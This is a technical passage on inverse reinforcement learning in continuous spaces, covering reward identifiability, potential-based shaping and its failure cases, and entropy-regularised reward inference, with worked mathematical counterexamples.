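If any function can be a reward, expected rewards may not exist, because some functions are too irregular to integrate. Requiring rewards to be measurable avoids this problem and still allows every function anyone is likely to write down, but a measurable reward can have an infinite expected return. Bounded measurable rewards have finite returns, and the transition operators map bounded measurable functions of the state to bounded measurable functions of state and action. Many proofs from the finite case then still work with a supremum in place of a maximum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use bounded measurable rewards.

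Restricting rewards to continuous or Lipschitz functions can only reduce the ambiguity, since it removes candidates from each group of rewards that fit the same data. The restriction is legitimate only if the true reward belongs to the smaller class. A reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside it jumps at the boundary, so Kamoutsi and colleagues' class excludes it, as does any class of continuous functions. If the demonstrator has such a goal, a learner restricted to continuous rewards will get the wrong answer however much data it has.

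The class of potentials has to match the class of rewards, and this is easy to get wrong. Let the state be a point on a circle, written as a fraction s of a full turn, and suppose that every action moves the agent from s to 2s, ignoring whole turns. The reward cos(2πs) is as smooth as one could wish. For γ = 0.9 its value function is

V(s) = Σₜ 0.9ᵗ cos(2π · 2ᵗs).

At 0 every cosine in V is 1, while at 2⁻ⁿ the cosine for t = n − 1 is −1. V therefore falls by at least 2 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 2⁻ⁿ. The ratio of the fall to the distance is at least 4 × 1.8ⁿ⁻¹, which grows without limit as n increases, so V is not Lipschitz, although it is continuous.

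The agent's actions do not affect its state here, so it behaves the same under the reward cos(2πs) as under a reward of zero. The two rewards differ by shaping with Φ = −V, and no other bounded potential produces the same difference. Describing the ambiguity of Lipschitz rewards using only Lipschitz potentials would miss this pair.

Kamoutsi and colleagues state that their assumptions make the optimal value function Lipschitz. The doubling circle satisfies the assumptions as listed, but its optimal value function is not Lipschitz, so a further assumption is needed. Assuming γL < 1 is enough, where L is the largest factor by which their transition condition lets one step stretch distances. In the doubling circle, γL = 1.8.

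Continuous rewards with continuous potentials don't have this problem. If a bounded potential Φ produces a continuous shaping term u(s) = γ(P_aΦ)(s) − Φ(s), then repeated substitution gives Φ = −Σₜ γᵗP_aᵗu. Each term is continuous under the continuity condition on transitions. The sum converges uniformly, so Φ is continuous too.

### Equal everywhere, or equal where the data go

Let the state s be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the agent choose once between left and right. The expert always goes left. One candidate reward is 1 for left and 0 for right in every state. Another is identical except at s = 0.5, where it is 1 for right and 0 for left. Always going left maximizes expected return under both, because s is exactly 0.5 with probability zero.

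Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove the general condition for a reward to be feasible, assuming bounded rewards and a finite horizon. With finitely many states, a reward belongs to the feasible set when the expert's actions have the highest optimal Q-value in every state that the expert visits with positive probability. With infinitely many states, this condition may fail on any set of states that the expert visits with probability zero, so the reward may favour other actions there. These exceptions remain even when the expert's policy is known, and for that case Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm whose input includes every set of states that differs from the set of visited states only by a set of probability zero.

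The lemma depends on what "optimal" means. Lazzati and colleagues call a policy optimal if it has the highest expected return from the starting distribution. Skalse's thesis uses a stricter definition, under which an optimal policy takes a best action in every state. Skalse notes that a policy can maximise expected return while acting badly in states it visits with probability zero. Under the stricter definition, the second reward in the example is not feasible. For finite environments, Skalse also assumes that some policy can reach each state, and points out that unreachable states can be deleted. On a continuum, every individual state may have probability zero, so deleting all such states could leave none.

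Which sets can be ignored also depends on the agent. Suppose the action is the agent's next position, anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent gets there exactly, and being at 0.5 earns an extra reward of 100. A perfect optimiser goes straight to 0.5. An entropy-regularised agent draws its next position from a density and lands on 0.5 with probability zero, so the bonus changes neither its value function nor its policy, except possibly at 0.5 itself. The bonus can therefore be detected only in data from the optimiser. If each move also had random error with a density, every policy would reach 0.5 with probability zero, and the optimiser would ignore the bonus too.

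Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for entropy-regularised agents with a given starting distribution and transitions, the optimal policies for all bounded rewards assign probability zero to the same sets of states and actions. An observer can therefore tell, without first knowing the reward, which changes to it are undetectable. This does not hold for perfect optimisers, since two with different goals may visit entirely different states.

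Their result treats the data as a distribution over trajectories. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes the policy is known in every state, even those the agent almost never enters, so it reaches a stronger conclusion. It shows that once a normalisation has removed the freedom to shape the reward, in every state the bounded reward is unique except on a negligible set of actions.

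Continuity removes much of this ambiguity, because two continuous rewards that differ at a point also differ on a neighbourhood of it. So if every neighbourhood has positive probability under the data distribution, two continuous rewards that agree except on a set of probability zero must agree everywhere. In the left-right example, a continuous reward that strictly favoured right at 0.5 would also favour it slightly to either side, which would be inconsistent with the expert's choices there. This argument does not apply to regions that the data do not cover. Without continuity, a difference that is undetectable now may matter later, for instance in a new environment where every episode starts at exactly 0.5.

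### The measure behind entropy

Even when the action set is finite, entropy relies on an unstated convention that each listed action counts once. Suppose a machine has two identical buttons for "left" and one for "right", all with equal Q-values. An entropy-regularised agent presses each button a third of the time. An observer who records only the direction sees left twice as often as right and infers that the Q-value of left is higher by λ log 2.

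With a continuum of actions, the same issue arises from the scale on which one measures them. The entropy is now −∫π(a|s) log π(a|s) da, and da depends on the choice of coordinate. Suppose one observer records a positive quantity a, such as a dose, and another records b = log a. The two densities describe the same behaviour, so they must assign the same probability to the same range of doses:

π_b(b|s) = π_a(a|s) · da/db = a · π_a(a|s).

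Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives λ log π_b = λ log π_a + λ log a. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the reward is λ log π plus terms that depend only on v and the transitions. For the same v, the second observer therefore infers a reward λ log a higher than the first observer does.

Suppose an agent with a single state and λ = 1 chooses doses from 1 to 10 with equal density. The first observer, who measures the dose itself, concludes that the agent is indifferent. The second, who measures the natural logarithm b of the dose, sees a density proportional to eᵇ and concludes that a dose of 10 is worth 2.30 more than a dose of 1. An optimiser given the second reward would always choose a dose of 10.

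The discrepancy cannot be a shaping term with a bounded potential in any environment, provided there is more than one action. Suppose γ(P_aΦ)(s) − Φ(s) = λ log a for all s and a, and let M and m be the supremum and infimum of Φ. Since P_aΦ is an average of values of Φ, it lies between m and M. Then

Φ(s) = γ(P_aΦ)(s) − λ log a

is at most γM − λ log a and at least γm − λ log a. Taking the supremum of the left side gives λ log a ≤ −(1 − γ)M, and taking the infimum gives λ log a ≥ −(1 − γ)m. But m ≤ M, so both inequalities can hold only if log a has the same value for every action. The argument works for any reward that depends on the action alone.

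A smooth change of action coordinate b = h(a) changes the inferred reward by −λ log|h'(a)|. Converting from grams to ounces makes h' constant, so it only adds a harmless constant to the reward. Recording the action as a fraction of a state-dependent maximum k(s) adds λ log k(s). This term is the same for every action in a state, but it makes some states look more attractive than others, and in general it is not shaping.

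Restricting the form of the reward may not reveal the problem. In their linear-quadratic example, Cao and colleagues integrate over a. If someone recorded c = eᵃ instead and integrated over c, the inferred reward would change by −λa. A quadratic reward plus a linear term is still quadratic, so the wrong coordinate would produce a plausible answer. Assuming that the reward is bounded can reveal the problem in some cases. For example, if a lies in (0, 1] and the agent chooses uniformly, the reward inferred from log a falls to minus infinity as a approaches 0, so no bounded reward fits.

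*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the choice explicit by starting with a finite reference measure on the actions and defining the policy's density relative to it. Rescaled to total mass one, this measure is the distribution from which an agent would choose if all its actions had equal Q-values. It is therefore an assumption about the agent, and one could in principle test it by observing the agent in that situation. Exactly optimal behaviour requires no such assumption, since the best dose is the same on either scale. Comparisons of returns don't require it either, as long as the returns contain no entropy bonus.

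### A circle without noise

Whether a reward is identifiable can depend on the chosen class of rewards and sense of equality. For example, suppose the state is again a point s on a circle, measured as a fraction of a turn. At each step the agent either stays where it is or rotates by α, an irrational fraction of a turn such as √2 − 1, without noise. The reward r(s) depends only on the state. The observer knows this and sees the exact policy of an entropy-regularised agent at every s.

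Staying and rotating earn the same immediate reward, so it cancels from the difference in Q-values:

λ log(π(rotate|s)/π(stay|s)) = γ(V(s + α) − V(s)).

If V + w is another value function that fits the same policy, then w(s + α) = w(s) for every s, and the corresponding reward is r(s) + (1 − γ)w(s). Conversely, for any bounded w with this property, adding (1 − γ)w to the reward changes V to V + w and does not change the policy. The data therefore determine V only up to the addition of a bounded function that the rotation does not change.

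If w is continuous, it must be constant. It has the same value at s, s + α, s + 2α and so on, and because α is irrational these points come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle.

If w is bounded and measurable, it is constant except on a set of length zero. Let c_k be the integral of w(s)exp(−2πiks) around the circle, for a whole number k. The rotation leaves w unchanged, so c_k = exp(2πikα)c_k. For k ≠ 0 the product kα is never a whole number, so the exponential is not 1 and c_k must be 0, which leaves only the constant term of the Fourier series.

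The exception on a set of length zero does occur. The points that lie a whole number of rotations from a given starting point, in either direction, form an orbit. An orbit is countable, so its length is zero. If w is 10 on one orbit and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, the reward rises by 1 on that orbit. An agent that starts there receives the extra 1 at every step whatever it does, and an agent that starts anywhere else never receives it. If w may be any bounded function, it can take a separate value on each of the uncountably many orbits.

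| Allowed rewards | Sense of equality | Does the policy determine r up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Everywhere | Yes |
| Bounded and measurable | Except on a set of length zero | Yes |
| Bounded and measurable | Everywhere | No, whole orbits can shift |
| Any bounded function | Everywhere | No, one free number for each orbit |

All four rows describe the same agent, environment and data. The agent never leaves the orbit it starts on, so its behaviour doesn't reveal how rewards on one orbit compare with rewards on another. In the two rows with a positive answer, the comparison comes from assuming that the reward is regular enough to link neighbouring points. The second row is more practical because it still allows a reward that jumps at the edge of a goal region.

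In the finite setting, Cao and colleagues prove that if an action-independent reward exists, the policy determines it up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions w for which P_aw is the same for every action a. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an equivalent condition. On the circle, whether the condition holds depends on which functions w are allowed and on whether "constant" means constant everywhere or almost everywhere.

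For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues turn the criterion into a test on the graph of states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, and links can be chained. The reward is identifiable exactly when chains of links join all the states. The test succeeds for five states in a circle if the agent can stay or move one place round. On the continuous circle, s and s + α are linked, but the test fails because a finite chain never leaves the orbit. (Noise with a density would let the agent cross between orbits.) This result is correct for arbitrary rewards, but continuous rewards are identifiable here.

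## Checking that potential shaping still leaves behaviour unchanged

The cancelling sum that makes potential shaping harmless in finite environments is plain algebra, so it holds on any state space. After T steps, shaping has added

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

to the return, so over an infinite path it adds −Φ(s₀) plus the limit of γᵀΦ(s_T), if that limit exists. With finitely many states the limit is always zero. With infinitely many it may not be, and then it can depend on what the agent does.

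If |Φ| never exceeds some bound M, the leftover term γᵀE_π[Φ(s_T)] is at most γᵀM in absolute value, so it vanishes as T grows. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) states this result for arbitrary sets of states and actions, so bounded potentials are safe in any space. The Bellman equation proof also works if we replace the largest gap between two bounded solutions with the least upper bound of that gap. For an unbounded potential, we have to check the vanishing-tail condition, which requires this term to go to zero for every policy π and every starting state.

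### A potential that reverses the best choice

Let the states be 0, 1, 2 and so on, with γ = 0.9. The agent can stay, for a reward of 0.05, or move up one state, for a reward of 0. The potential Φ(s) = 0.9⁻ˢ grows just fast enough to offset the discounting.

| From state 0 | Stay for ever | Move for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Original return | 0.5 | 0 |
| −Φ(0) | −1 | −1 |
| Limit of γᵀΦ(s_T) | 0 | 1 |
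| Shaped return | −0.5 | 0 |

The optimal policy flips in every state. After shaping, moving always gives a reward of 0, while staying in state s gives a reward of 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.9⁻ˢ, which is always negative.

Checking the Bellman equation would not reveal the problem. The original value function is 0.5 in every state, and subtracting the potential gives 0.5 − 0.9⁻ˢ. The result solves the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and an agent that acted on it would stay. But the zero function is also a solution, and it is the true optimal value function. The gap between the two solutions has no upper bound, so the usual uniqueness argument doesn't apply.

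In this environment Φ(s) = bˢ is safe for any positive b below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because the agent climbs at most one state per step and (0.9b)ᵀ goes to zero. More generally, Φ is safe if there is a positive function w with |Φ| ≤ w and P_a w ≤ κw for every action, where κ < 1/γ. The expected tail is then at most (γκ)ᵀw(s₀), which also goes to zero. For a queue that gains at most one customer per step, the potential Φ(s) = s passes this test with w(s) = s + 10, since w grows by a factor of at most 1.1 per step and 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which is below 1.

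Quadratic potentials are natural in control problems with quadratic rewards, but they can change which policy is optimal when actions are unbounded. Suppose s' = s + a and the reward is −s² − a². An agent that always chooses a = s doubles its state at every step and receives a reward of −2s². With γ = 0.9, shaping by Φ(s) = s² adds 0.9 × 4s² − s² = 2.6s², so the agent now receives 0.6s² per step and its return is infinite. Policies whose original return is finite are unaffected, because the sum of γᵗE[sₜ²] is then finite and its terms must tend to zero. Cao and colleagues assume finite expected reward in their linear-quadratic example, which would exclude this shaped reward.

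The vanishing-tail condition requires the expected tail to vanish, so checking paths one at a time is not enough. Suppose a gambler's stake x becomes 2x/0.9 with probability one half and otherwise drops to 0 and stays there. Let Φ(x) = x and γ = 0.9. The stake eventually reaches 0 with probability one, so the tail vanishes on almost every path. Yet the expected tail, γᵀE[x_T], equals the initial stake x₀ for every T. Adding up the shaping terms along each path and then averaging gives −x₀, while averaging each term before adding gives 0. The expected return therefore has no definite value here, and the condition excludes this case.

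Potentials that change over time need the same check, even when there are finitely many states. Jenner and colleagues recover an earlier result that the shaping term γΦ(s',t+1) − Φ(s,t) also cancels along a path. But if Φ(s,t) = γ⁻ᵗφ(s), the term left after T steps is φ(s_T), which discounting does not shrink.

### Potentials that imitate any reward

The shaped rewards in the stay-or-move example are unbounded, so a learner who knows that rewards are bounded would never consider them. That knowledge is not always enough. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, the states are the integers, and an agent at 0 chooses left or right and then keeps moving away from 0. (The rule as they write it also allows jumps from one side to the other, which their argument has to exclude.)

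Suppose an agent starts at 0 and moves either right forever or left forever. Each step right gives a reward of 1 and each step left gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 for going right and 0 for going left. But this reward is exactly a shaping term. Let Φ be zero at 0 and everywhere to the left, and let Φ(n) = 0.9⁻¹ + 0.9⁻² + … + 0.9⁻ⁿ on the right. Then γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left. On the right, the discounted potential γⁿΦ(n) tends to 10, which is the whole return.

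Every reward in this environment is a shaping term of some potential. A theorem that identified the reward "up to shaping" would therefore rule out no rewards here unless it restricted the potentials. The same is true whenever the state records the whole history, because only one path leads to each state.

Such potentials exist only in environments where the agent can't return to some states. Suppose the shaping term never exceeds C in absolute value, but |Φ(s)| exceeds C/(1 − γ) by e > 0 at some state s. Since |γΦ(s')| ≥ |Φ(s)| − C, the excess is at least e/γ at every possible next state s'. It keeps growing along every path from s, so no path leads back to s. Therefore, if every state lies on a possible loop, a shaping term bounded by C in absolute value always comes from a potential bounded by C/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

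### Whether anything else is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If adding a term F never changes the optimal policies, whatever the original reward and dynamics, then F is a shaping term. Their proof allows the dynamics to include a jump from any state to any other, which a robot arm cannot make. Jenner and colleagues require F to leave the optimal policies unchanged only for dynamics that respect a given list of possible transitions. They assume that whenever a state has two possible successors, there are two different actions, one able to lead to each. Under this assumption, a bounded F meets the requirement exactly when it is a shaping term with a bounded potential.

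To see why, take two infinite paths from the same state and choose deterministic dynamics in which the agent can follow either. If the reward is zero, every policy is optimal. If F had a larger total along one path than the other, adding it would make some policies suboptimal. So the total of F depends only on where a path starts, and the potential is minus that total. The published proof uses a start distribution that gives every state positive probability. This is impossible on a continuum, but it is enough to start in the state where the two paths begin.

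Jenner and colleagues also give a local test for shaping that avoids infinite paths. It compares the discounted rewards of two-step paths that share a start and an end. With the shaping terms tabulated in the first section, the path A, A, B collects 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the path A, B, B collects 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 8.1. If the totals match for all such pairs, and any two first steps from a state can rejoin at the second step, a bounded reward must be a shaping term. Two first steps can always rejoin if the agent can undo its last move. On the one-way walk, different first steps never rejoin, so every reward passes the test.

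### When the dynamics are fixed

Most applications involve one known environment. By the ranking theorem, two rewards in a finite environment order all policies the same way only if they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and positive rescaling. The proof requires the set of occupancy measures to be convex, but not to have finitely many corners. Kamoutsi and colleagues characterise the occupancy measures on a continuous space as the non-negative measures that satisfy one linear equation, so any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy.

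Now take rewards r₁(s,a) and r₂(s,a) that order policies alike, and pick two policies with different returns under r₁. A third policy whose return lies between them ties with some mixture of the two. It must tie with the same mixture under r₂, so its return under r₂ lies at the same fraction of the way between the two. Policies outside the range work the same way, with one of the original two in the middle. Hence there is a c > 0 for which h = r₂ − cr₁ gives every policy the same return. (If r₁ gives all policies the same return, so does r₂, and any c will do.)

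If this holds from every state, call the common return V(s). Taking action a first and then following any policy must also give V(s), so

h(s,a) = V(s) − γ(P_aV)(s),

and h is the averaged shaping term with Φ = −V. The argument works for bounded measurable rewards on any space and uses neither compactness nor continuity.

If policies are compared from a single start distribution, the equation may not hold everywhere. Let V be the value function of some policy under h. If an action did better than V on a set of states and actions where some policy spends time, switching to it there would raise the expected return, contradicting the assumption that all returns are equal. An action that did worse would lower the return, which is also a contradiction. The equation therefore holds except on a set where no policy spends any time. In a continuous state space, that set may include nearly every state.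 For example, an agent that starts at one point of the circle from the previous section, and can only stay or rotate by an irrational fraction of a turn, reaches only countably many points, so the equation may fail at all the others.

Continuity closes much of this gap. If the spaces are compact and the transitions and rewards are continuous, we can take V to be the optimal value function for h, and V is then continuous too. The equation therefore holds wherever policies spend time and at every limit of such points. On the circle, the points the agent can reach come arbitrarily close to every other point, so one starting point is enough. Behaviour still doesn't determine whether the equation holds in a sealed room that no policy can enter.

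Overlooking the gap can invalidate a result. Kamoutsi and colleagues work with costs to minimise, and accept a cost c if some Lipschitz function u makes the slack c − u + γP_au non-negative everywhere and zero on average over the expert's visits. To exclude constant costs, which explain any behaviour, they also require the slack to integrate to 1 over the whole space. Their proof that this requirement excludes constant costs shows only that u equals the value function almost everywhere under the start distribution. Suppose the states and actions each fill the interval from 0 to 1, the agent starts at 0, every action leaves the state unchanged, and γ = 0.9. With c = 0 and u(s) = −20s, the slack is 20s − 18s = 2s. This is zero at the expert's state, non-negative everywhere, and has an integral of 1, so the zero cost is accepted. The proof would hold if the start distribution gave positive probability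 to every open set.

### Limits and approximations

Suppose a reward is not a shaping term but can be approximated by shaping terms as closely as we like. Then no amount of precision in the data would separate it from the harmless changes. For bounded potentials this cannot happen. Write ‖u‖ for the largest absolute value of u, or the least upper bound if there is no largest. Since |(P_au)(s)| ≤ ‖u‖,

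|u(s)| ≤ |u(s) − γ(P_au)(s)| + γ‖u‖,

and taking the upper bound over all states and actions gives

‖u − γP_au‖ ≥ (1 − γ)‖u‖.

If a sequence of shaping terms converges uniformly, applying this inequality to differences between their potentials shows that the potentials also converge uniformly. Their limit is a bounded potential that produces the limiting reward, so the set of shaping terms is closed. The inequality also limits how much an error grows. At γ = 0.9, a shaping term of size 0.01 comes from a potential no larger than 0.1, and at γ = 0.99, from one no larger than 1.

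On compact spaces with continuous transitions, continuous shaping terms come from continuous potentials, so the set of shaping terms is closed among continuous rewards too. A standard separation theorem then gives, for any continuous reward outside this set, a signed measure under which that reward has a non-zero integral and every shaping term integrates to zero. Any such measure is, up to scale, the difference between the occupancy measures of two policies with the same start distribution, so the two policies earn different returns under that reward.

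An approximate version also holds, without compactness. If two policies with the same start have returns that differ by δ, the reward is at least (1 − γ)δ/2 away from every shaping term, because changing the reward by at most ε changes each return by at most ε/(1 − γ). Conversely, if the returns of all policies from each state lie within δ of one another, the reward is within δ of a shaping term. This follows from comparing V(s), where V is the value function of any policy, with the return from taking action a in s and then following that policy.

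Data usually let us bound the average error rather than the largest one. Jenner and colleagues prove closedness for mean-square error under a condition similar to having self-loops: for every set M of states, transitions from M back into M must carry at least a fixed fraction of the weight of M. This is very demanding in a continuous space. If the noise has a bounded density, the chance of landing back in a tiny interval shrinks with the interval, and the condition fails. Jenner and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough.

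Discounted data do in fact avoid the problem. Suppose the transitions follow the discounted occupancy measure of some policy. Each next state is also a current state one step later, discounted by a further factor γ, so any set of states carries at most 1/γ times as much weight among next states as among current ones. The root-mean-square size of γΦ(s') is therefore at most √γ times that of Φ(s), and the triangle inequality gives

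RMS(γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) ≥ (1 − √γ) RMS(Φ).

At γ = 0.9 the constant is about 0.051, roughly half the constant for the largest error. The bound holds without self-loops, but it does not cover states that the policy never visits.

### Continuous time

In continuous time the agent maximises the expected integral of e^(−ρt)r(sₜ,aₜ), where ρ is the discount rate. Over a short interval τ the discount factor is about 1 − ρτ, and the expected potential at the end is about Φ + τLΦ. Here L is the generator of the dynamics, which gives the expected rate of change of a function of the state under the current action. If we substitute both into γP_aΦ − Φ, divide by τ and let τ shrink, the shaping term becomes

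LΦ − ρΦ.

For deterministic motion ds/dt = f(s,a), LΦ is f·∇Φ, the rate at which Φ changes along the motion. In one dimension, random noise of size σ adds ½σ²Φ'' to LΦ. When Φ is smooth and the expectations exist, the discounted shaping terms up to time T integrate to e^(−ρT)E[Φ(s_T)] − Φ(s₀), so the vanishing-tail condition has the same form as before. If the state grows like eᵗ, the potential Φ(x) = x meets this condition only when ρ > 1.

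Suppose an agent controls its velocity v on a track from 0 to 1, with potential Φ(x) = x and discount rate ρ = 0.1. Shaping then adds a reward of v − 0.1x per unit of time. Travelling from 0 to 1 at unit speed gives a discounted total of about 0.905. Waiting at 1 forever after that loses 0.1 per unit of time, which also discounts to about 0.905, so the net effect is zero. If the position were noisy and someone left out the second-derivative term, the result would in general no longer be shaping. With Φ(x) = x³, for example, the missing term is 3σ²x, so omitting it makes some positions more attractive than others.

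The inequality used to prove closedness also carries over, with ρ in place of 1 − γ. At a state where Φ is largest, its expected rate of change LΦ cannot be positive, so ‖ρΦ − LΦ‖ ≥ ρ‖Φ‖.

Jenner and colleagues compare shaping with a gauge transformation in classical mechanics, which adds the time derivative dΦ/dt to the Lagrangian. A physical system follows a path that makes the Lagrangian's integral over time stationary, and adding dΦ/dt changes this integral only by terms at the two ends of the path. The mechanical version has no discounting, and their discounted version uses discrete time steps, so the comparison does not cover the continuous-time discounted term LΦ − ρΦ. Continuous-time inverse control is an older subject, and Kamoutsi and colleagues build on a method that uses occupancy measures to infer costs in deterministic systems with polynomial dynamics.

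### The same order under all dynamics

A learner that will use a reward in new environments needs it to order policies correctly there too. In 2025 Skalse asked which pairs of rewards order policies the same way under all transition probabilities, and listed the question as unsolved even for finite environments. Shaping and positive rescaling always preserve the order, but he gave a counterexample to the guess that no other changes to the reward do.

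Both rewards in the counterexample are zero except for one action a in one state s₀. Under R₁ the action pays 1 if it leads to s₁ and 0.1 if it leads to s₂, while R₂ swaps the two amounts. If the action leads to s₁ with probability p and to s₂ with probability q, its expected reward is p + 0.1q under R₁ and 0.1p + q under R₂. These are either both positive or both zero. So in any one environment, both rewards rank policies the same way, by how often they take a in s₀, with earlier occasions counting for more. But shaping and rescaling cannot turn one reward into the other. The ranking theorem for fixed dynamics allows a different scale c in each environment, and here c ranges from 0.1, when the action always leads to s₁, to 10, when it always leads to s₂.

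This does not contradict the theorem of Jenner and colleagues, which applies only to a term that leaves behaviour unchanged when added to every reward. R₂ − R₁ is not such a term, because adding it to a reward of zero would break ties.

Skalse and Abate answer a stricter version of the question, which compares arbitrary probability distributions over trajectories from a given state, including pairs that no single environment could produce. Two rewards order all these distributions the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive rescaling. The rewards in the counterexample fail this test, because R₁ ranks a trajectory through s₁ above one through s₂, and R₂ ranks them the other way round.

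The difficulty is that shaping terms depend on the next state. Suppose r₁ and r₂ depend only on s and a, and order policies alike for all dynamics and all start distributions. Let A be a state in which r₁ distinguishes two actions, and let B be any other state. If A and B are impossible to leave, shaping terms are functions of the state alone, so the ranking theorem gives r₂ = cr₁ + b(s) on these two states. Now suppose the dynamics in B change so that one action stays there and every other action leads to A. The two actions in A still fix the same c. In B, b(B) must equal γΦ(B) − Φ(B) for staying and γΦ(A) − Φ(B) for leaving, so Φ(A) = Φ(B) and b(A) = b(B). The rewards therefore differ by a positive scale and a constant. If neither reward depends on the action, comparing staying in one state with a lottery over two others gives the same result. Since the argument involves only a few states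 at a time, it also works for bounded rewards on a continuous space.

For rewards that depend on the next state, the counterexample still works on a continuum if the allowed dynamics can bring the agent to s₀ exactly. If all transitions and the start distribution have densities, and every reward is bounded, changing the reward at a single state has no effect on returns. Spreading the change over a region does not restore the counterexample, though others may exist. The dynamics could send one part of the region to s₁ and another to s₂, and the two rewards would then rank visiting those parts differently.

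Skalse also asked when two rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. He conjectured that this happens only when they order all policies alike under all dynamics, except where the optimal policies do not depend on the dynamics. As worded, the conjecture is false. Let there be two states, with three actions in each:

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
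| Risky | 0, or −1 if it leads to state 2 | 0, or −2 if it leads to state 2 |
| Costly | −2 | −1 |

The best possible return is 0 under both rewards. An optimal policy avoids the costly action and takes the risky one only where it cannot lead to state 2. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies under any given dynamics, although those policies vary with the dynamics. But the two rewards can rank suboptimal policies differently. If the risky action always leads to state 2 and γ = 0.9, always taking it returns −10 under the first reward and −20 under the second, while always taking the costly action returns −20 under the first and −10 under the second.

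## Inferring rewards from randomised near-optimal behaviour

In a finite environment, by Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, the rewards consistent with an entropy-regularised agent's policy π are

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ(P_a v)(s),

one for each choice of the value function v. On a continuous space the formula still makes sense if π(a|s) is a density. The part that needs a new proof is that an agent with reward f really has the value function v and therefore follows π. This is true whenever v is bounded. For unbounded v it can fail, and it does fail for some rewards in the one continuous model that Cao and colleagues solve.

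### Bounded value functions

Let V be the agent's true value function, suppose for now that it is bounded, and set g = (V − v)/λ. As in the finite proof, substituting f into the equation for V gives

exp(g(s)) = ∫ π(a|s) exp(γ(P_a g)(s)) da.

There may be no state where g is smallest, so let m be the infimum of g. Since P_a g is an average of values of g, it is at least m, and the equation gives g(s) ≥ γm for every s. Taking the infimum of the left side gives m ≥ γm, so m cannot be negative. The same steps with the supremum M give M ≤ γM, so M cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere and V equals v. The argument works even if g never equals m or M, but it requires both to be finite.

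A second argument drops the assumption that V is bounded, and it also shows what goes wrong when v is not. Take any rival policy ρ with a density and add up its expected rewards and entropy bonuses over T steps. Each step contributes λ log π − λ log ρ + v(s_t) − γv(s_{t+1}) on average, and the terms in v cancel in sequence. The total is

v(s₀) − γᵀE_ρ[v(s_T)] − λ Σ_{t<T} γᵗ E_ρ[KL(ρ‖π at s_t)].

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(ρ/π) over actions drawn from ρ. It is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree almost everywhere. If v is bounded, the middle term vanishes as T grows. The policy π then earns exactly v(s₀), and every other policy earns v(s₀) minus a penalty for departing from π. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the finite-horizon version, in which the value after the last step is zero, so there is no leftover term.

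### What the policy must look like

The formula contains log π, so the policy must have a density that is positive for almost every action. A policy that always takes one exact action from a continuum has no density, and no entropy-regularised agent would use it, because its entropy is minus infinity. If the density is zero on some range of actions, the formula assigns those actions a reward of minus infinity.

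For rewards built from the formula, ∫exp(Q(s,a)/λ)da is finite, as required, when Q is computed from v, because exp((Q − v)/λ) equals π, which integrates to 1. The inferred reward depends on the scale used to measure actions, as the section on state spaces and rewards explained.

Whether f is bounded depends on log π. Suppose actions lie between 0 and 1 and the policy has density 2a in every state. With v = 0 and λ = 1, the inferred reward is log(2a), which falls to minus infinity as a approaches 0. The reward remains unbounded for any other bounded v. Conversely, if the reward is bounded and the measure on actions has finite total mass, then Q and V are bounded and so is log π. Under these conditions, a policy is consistent with some bounded reward exactly when its log-density is bounded over all states and almost all actions.

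If log π is unbounded, the theorem still holds for bounded v, but some of the other policies being compared may have an infinite expected reward and an infinite entropy of opposite sign, which leaves their total undefined. Requiring both terms to be finite for every policy in the comparison avoids this.

Any policy with a bounded log-density satisfies these conditions, however the agent chose its actions, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent is an entropy-regularised optimiser.

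When the policy comes from data, it is known only in the states that the data cover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore assumes that the next state after an observed action falls outside the covered region with probability zero. Without this assumption, v would be free on the uncovered states, and changing it there would change the inferred reward of every action that could lead to them. With it, and with log π bounded, every bounded reward that fits the policy has the form log π + c − γP_a c for some bounded function c, except on a set of probability zero. (The paper sets λ = 1.)

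Comparing policies in the observed environment does not require choosing c, because shaping shifts all their values by the same amount. The same paper notes that log π itself can then serve as the reward.

### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian model

In the continuous model of Cao and colleagues, where states and actions are real numbers, the next state is

s' = μ₀ + μ_s s + μ_a a + (σ₀ + σ_s s + σ_a a)Z,

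where Z is standard normal noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of s and a. The agent's policy is then a normal distribution with mean k₁s + k₂ and variance λk₃, and its value function is a quadratic

v(s) = b₂s² + b₁s + b₀.

The observer knows k₁, k₂ and k₃ from the policy. Neither v nor log π is bounded, so the proof above does not apply.

Theorem 6 of Cao and colleagues lists the quadratic rewards consistent with the policy. Up to a constant, they are

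−(a − k₁s − k₂)²/(2k₃)
+ b₂[s² − γ(μ₀ + μ_s s + μ_a a)² − γ(σ₀ + σ_s s + σ_a a)²]
+ b₁[(1 − γμ_s)s − γμ_a a].

The first line is λ log π, and the other two are v − γP_a v. Knowing that the reward is quadratic reduces the ambiguity from an arbitrary function to three undetermined numbers. One of them, b₀, only shifts the reward by a constant.

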